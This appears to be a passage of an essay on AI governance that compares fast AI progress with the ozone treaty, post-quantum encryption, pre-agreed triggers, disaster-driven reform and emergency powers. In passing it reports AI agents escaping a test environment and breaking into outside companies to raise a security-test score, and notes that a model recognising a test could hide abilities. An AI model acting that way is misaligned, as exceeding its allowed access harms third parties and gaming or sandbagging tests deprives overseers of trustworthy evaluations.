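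The limits set by the Montreal Protocol in 1987 were much too weak. According to figures Talbot cites, even if every country had obeyed them, chlorine in the atmosphere would have risen from about 3 parts per billion to 9 by 2050, and the ozone hole would disappear only once chlorine fell to about 2. The treaty succeeded because its members could tighten the limits later.

Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, experts review the science at least every four years. Members can then change the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. Six months after the official notice, the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new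 chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

| Meeting | What richer countries agreed for the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Halve their use by 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | End it by 1996 |

The London changes took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The meeting also set up a fund of up to $240 million over three years to help poorer countries switch, because China and India would not join without money and access to the new technology.

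The UN's weather agency ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). One weak year could be due to the weather, but Sunstein reports that worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had already fallen by more than 95% two decades ago.

Ozone was an easier problem than AI, partly because the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. The US government estimated that meeting the Montreal Protocol's limits would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If no other country had met the limits, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, or about 65 times the cost. These estimates rely on cancer forecasts up to 2165, but even if the benefits were a tenth as large, they would exceed the cost. By contrast, a country that acts alone to slow its AI companies may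 lose income and military power to rivals that carry on.

Only a few companies made most of the CFCs, and other chemicals could do the same jobs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol, because a ban offered it new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. In the case of frontier AI, no company has a safe substitute to sell.

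The Montreal Protocol's expert reviews are often held up as a model for other problems. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) questions the underlying assumption that science drives policy. The history partly supports this doubt, because American industry changed its position when substitutes became available as well as when the evidence improved. AI reports like the one by Bengio and colleagues may therefore achieve little while the most powerful countries expect limits on AI to do them more harm than good.

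A copy of the ozone treaty, with its reviews every four years, would also be too slow for AI. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 129 days, it would double about eleven times between reviews. Members would need to review the limits every few months. They would also need something to measure, and AI training is much harder to check from outside than chlorine in the air, which scientists can detect whoever released it. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track even the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

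### Preparing before the alarm

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers, but nobody could yet build one that large. In 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose *post-quantum* replacements, meaning encryption that a quantum computer could not break. They spent years attacking one another's proposals, and in 2022 two of them broke a leading candidate in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024.

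Whether that was late depends on how long a secret has to last. The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggests a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. An organisation is already too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that must keep records private for twenty years and needs ten years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption has to start thirty years before a quantum computer can break its current encryption. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have such a computer, so part of the harm may be done before anyone has built one, though not for messages that matter only for a day. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes this copying is already happening, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant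 encryption for national security systems* (2026).

In late 2026 it began to seem that *z* might be smaller than people had assumed. AI companies privately told the US government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption, although it saw no immediate threat (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Most new equipment for those systems was already required to support the new methods from 1 January 2027. American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

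They could make this decision because standards to switch to already existed. If NIST had waited for the warning before starting work, and still taken eight years, the standards would have arrived in late 2034.

But the standards alone didn't make organisations adopt them. Replacing encryption that still seems to work costs money and brings no visible benefit, and many organisations have put it off. The NSA warns in DiMolfetta's report that some equipment people buy today may be impossible to secure later, so the backlog could still be growing.

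The replacements may have weaknesses too. On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's three standards. The results included a new quantum attack that one of its internal models had found. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack does not break those standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends switching. NIST's third standard, a method for digital signatures, relies on different mathematics, which gives users a partial fallback.

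Otto concludes that readiness should be measured by agility rather than faith in any one algorithm. A system is agile if its owner can replace the encryption without rebuilding everything around it. Agility would have been worth recommending even if Shor had been wrong, and the recommendation is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer designs that people can correct after a mistake.

The equivalent preparation for AI is harder to identify. Cryptographers knew for decades which encryption would fail and what a replacement had to do, but nobody can write a similar specification for controlling a very capable AI system. Governments can still prepare in more general ways. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends placing technical experts throughout government, making rules easier to revise, and producing forecasts with specific numbers that officials can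 use. It also raises the concern that the EU's AI Act was premature and could tie European institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Institutions can decide in advance when to act by making an *if-then commitment*, which names a warning sign and the response to it. A company might promise that if a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of the idea, argued in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that people can agree on such promises even when they disagree about how soon the danger will come. Someone who thinks no model will ever have this ability loses little by promising to respond if one does.

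The trigger has to come well before the danger, because tests and safeguards both take time. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards, while the ability in question doubles every four months. These numbers are only an illustration. In the worst case, between the moment a model passes the trigger and the moment the safeguards are ready, the ability grows by a factor of

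2^((3 + 6)/4) ≈ 4.8

The company therefore has to set the trigger at about a fifth of the dangerous level. If its tests might also understate the ability by a factor of 2.3, the possible error in METR's time horizons, it has to set the trigger at about an eleventh of that level. A trigger that low will often go off for harmless models, and each time it does, the company will be tempted to raise it.

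Institutions can also act on a forecast. The barrier that protects Rotterdam from storm surges closes when computers predict that the sea will pass a certain level, because closing it takes hours and the water could reach the city in that time. Anthropic's safety policy works partly like this. Its threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

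A trigger that required an observed speed-up might not have gone off. METR had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, but people could have argued for months about whether that figure counted. But outsiders can't check an expectation. In Rotterdam, everyone can see the next morning how high the water came, and engineers can correct their forecasts. Anthropic has published little of the evidence behind its own forecast. A company could just as easily report that it expected no speed-up. METR's complaint about Anthropic's August risk report shows that Anthropic's public account can lag behind its internal data.

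Tests of current models can mislead, since a model that recognises a test could hide an ability that should have prompted institutions to act.

AI companies can rewrite their own safety promises. California's SB 53 limits this a little by making large developers follow the safety plans they publish and publicly explain any major change, though they can still weaken those plans.

### What alarming events do

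Governments often act only after something has gone badly wrong. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how Americans responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters draw attention to a problem, but the response depends heavily on whether an organised group already has proposals.

Congress has sometimes passed long-delayed laws after a disaster. In 1933 reformers proposed a bill to regulate medicines more strictly, but Congress did not pass it for several years. In the autumn of 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, many of them children. No law had required the company that sold it to test it for safety. Congress passed a new version of the bill in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Congress had also argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it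 passed a law 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, thinks international rules for AI may have to wait for a crisis like Chernobyl or the 2008 financial crash, when governments finally acted on risks that experts had long understood. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond to them. They moved this quickly partly because experts had already drafted guidelines on both subjects. Chatham House argues that crises usually produce some rules, but that their quality depends on earlier preparation.

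These examples are all disasters that led to reform, so they make reform look more likely than it is. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Congress then made it free for people to freeze their credit files but did not pass the general privacy law that many campaigners wanted.

Two events in 2026 tested how people respond to AI. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems first. According to Axios, the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards.

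The alarm about Mythos seems to have been partly right. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in detecting them was unclear.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused its training in response. Altman had been a leading supporter of faster progress, but within days he told reporters that he had discussed with the White House the "need" to slow down. The open letter from AI company employees appeared a week after the disclosure, and OpenAI had helped with its wording.

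Company leaders reacted within days and the administration within weeks, but eight months after the first event Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. That is slow compared with AI progress, since at METR's recent rate the length of task that AI can do would have nearly quadrupled in that time. It is not slow compared with the responses that led to the drug law or followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though people had died in the first case and the damage was on television every night in the second.

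It is also hard to tell how much the July incident changed. The FRONTIER Act reached Congress two days later, but its sponsors had published a draft in early June, so the incident can't have been why they wrote it. The incident may have helped, as Birkland would expect, by drawing attention to a proposal that already existed.

The public learned about both events because the companies chose to reveal them. If disclosure leads to strict rules, the next company has a reason to keep quiet, which is one argument for requiring companies to report serious incidents. Waiting for a warning is also risky. A small accident may come first and frighten people into acting, but with an engineered virus or a loss of control over AI, the first clear event could be the catastrophe.

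### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some tasks to future AI. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, for example, extra money spent now on searching by hand will help only until that AI arrives. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later.

Other tasks have to be done before more capable AI arrives. A group could use only moderately capable AI to seize a country. It would then control any more capable AI that followed, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power. Negotiating a treaty or training a generation of officials takes years, and leaders who take office before the most powerful AI arrives may still be in office when it does.

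Early rules can also last a long time. The last significant agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new ones by around 2027. They see this as a reason to take part now. But a bad early rule could last just as long, so it may be better to agree on a delay where possible. For instance, they suggest that countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, to give people time to decide how to share what is out there.

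Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, and that the winner would control everything. They could agree in advance that the loser will keep 20%. To see why both might accept, suppose each country values a share *q* of the world's resources at √*q*, so that the first fifth matters much more than the last. Without the agreement, each expects

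0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

and with it

0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both countries are better off with the agreement. But a country that becomes more than about 81% sure of winning would do better without it, so on these numbers the chance to make a deal disappears well before the race is over. The winner would also have a reason to break its promise afterwards, so the agreement is worth little without some means of enforcing it.

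Governments can also make sure they are able to use better AI when it arrives. Purchasing rules and worries about secrecy could keep officials from using it when they most need advice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a delay of a few months could make a large difference during very fast progress. They want developers to decide early what sort of adviser an AI system should be, because one that flatters a president could be worse than having no AI adviser.

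Much of this depends on the forecast that AI will bring a century's progress in a decade. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have time to learn as they go. Better purchasing rules and better-trained officials would be useful in either case, but a treaty on dividing up other star systems would be useful only if progress is that fast.

### When emergency powers stay

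A government that can act quickly can also do harm quickly, and its new powers may outlast the reason for them. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but never all the way back. Officials and businesses that benefited from the new powers fought to keep them, and the public got used to them. The government began taking income tax directly out of most wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and still does.

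Higgs's evidence is stronger for government's powers than for its size. Federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, but fell back to about 11% by 1948. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state than the United States, so crises can't be the whole explanation for government growth.

Emergency powers tend to remain in place. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that hundreds of special powers depended on them. Congress responded with a law that ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later.

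An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the person who holds the power can extend it alone, and works better if someone else has to agree. British ministers received sweeping powers over Covid-19 in March 2020 under a law with a two-year limit and votes in Parliament every six months, and most of the temporary powers ended on time. But legislatures can renew powers out of habit. If a legislature votes to renew a power 95% of the time, the power will last for twenty terms on average. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but each further extension, of at most three months, needs the votes of 60% of its members.

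Expiry dates can end good rules as well. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress had not extended it. A scheduled review may be safer for an AI rule than automatic expiry, particularly if opponents could end the rule just by blocking a vote.

The kind of power a government gets matters as much as how long it lasts. In an AI emergency, a government might want to order a company to stop running a model, or to take over the model and use it. Taking it over is much more dangerous, because a government that can replace its soldiers with AI may not care that its legal authority has run out. A law could let the government shut down a system in an emergency without giving it the right to use it.
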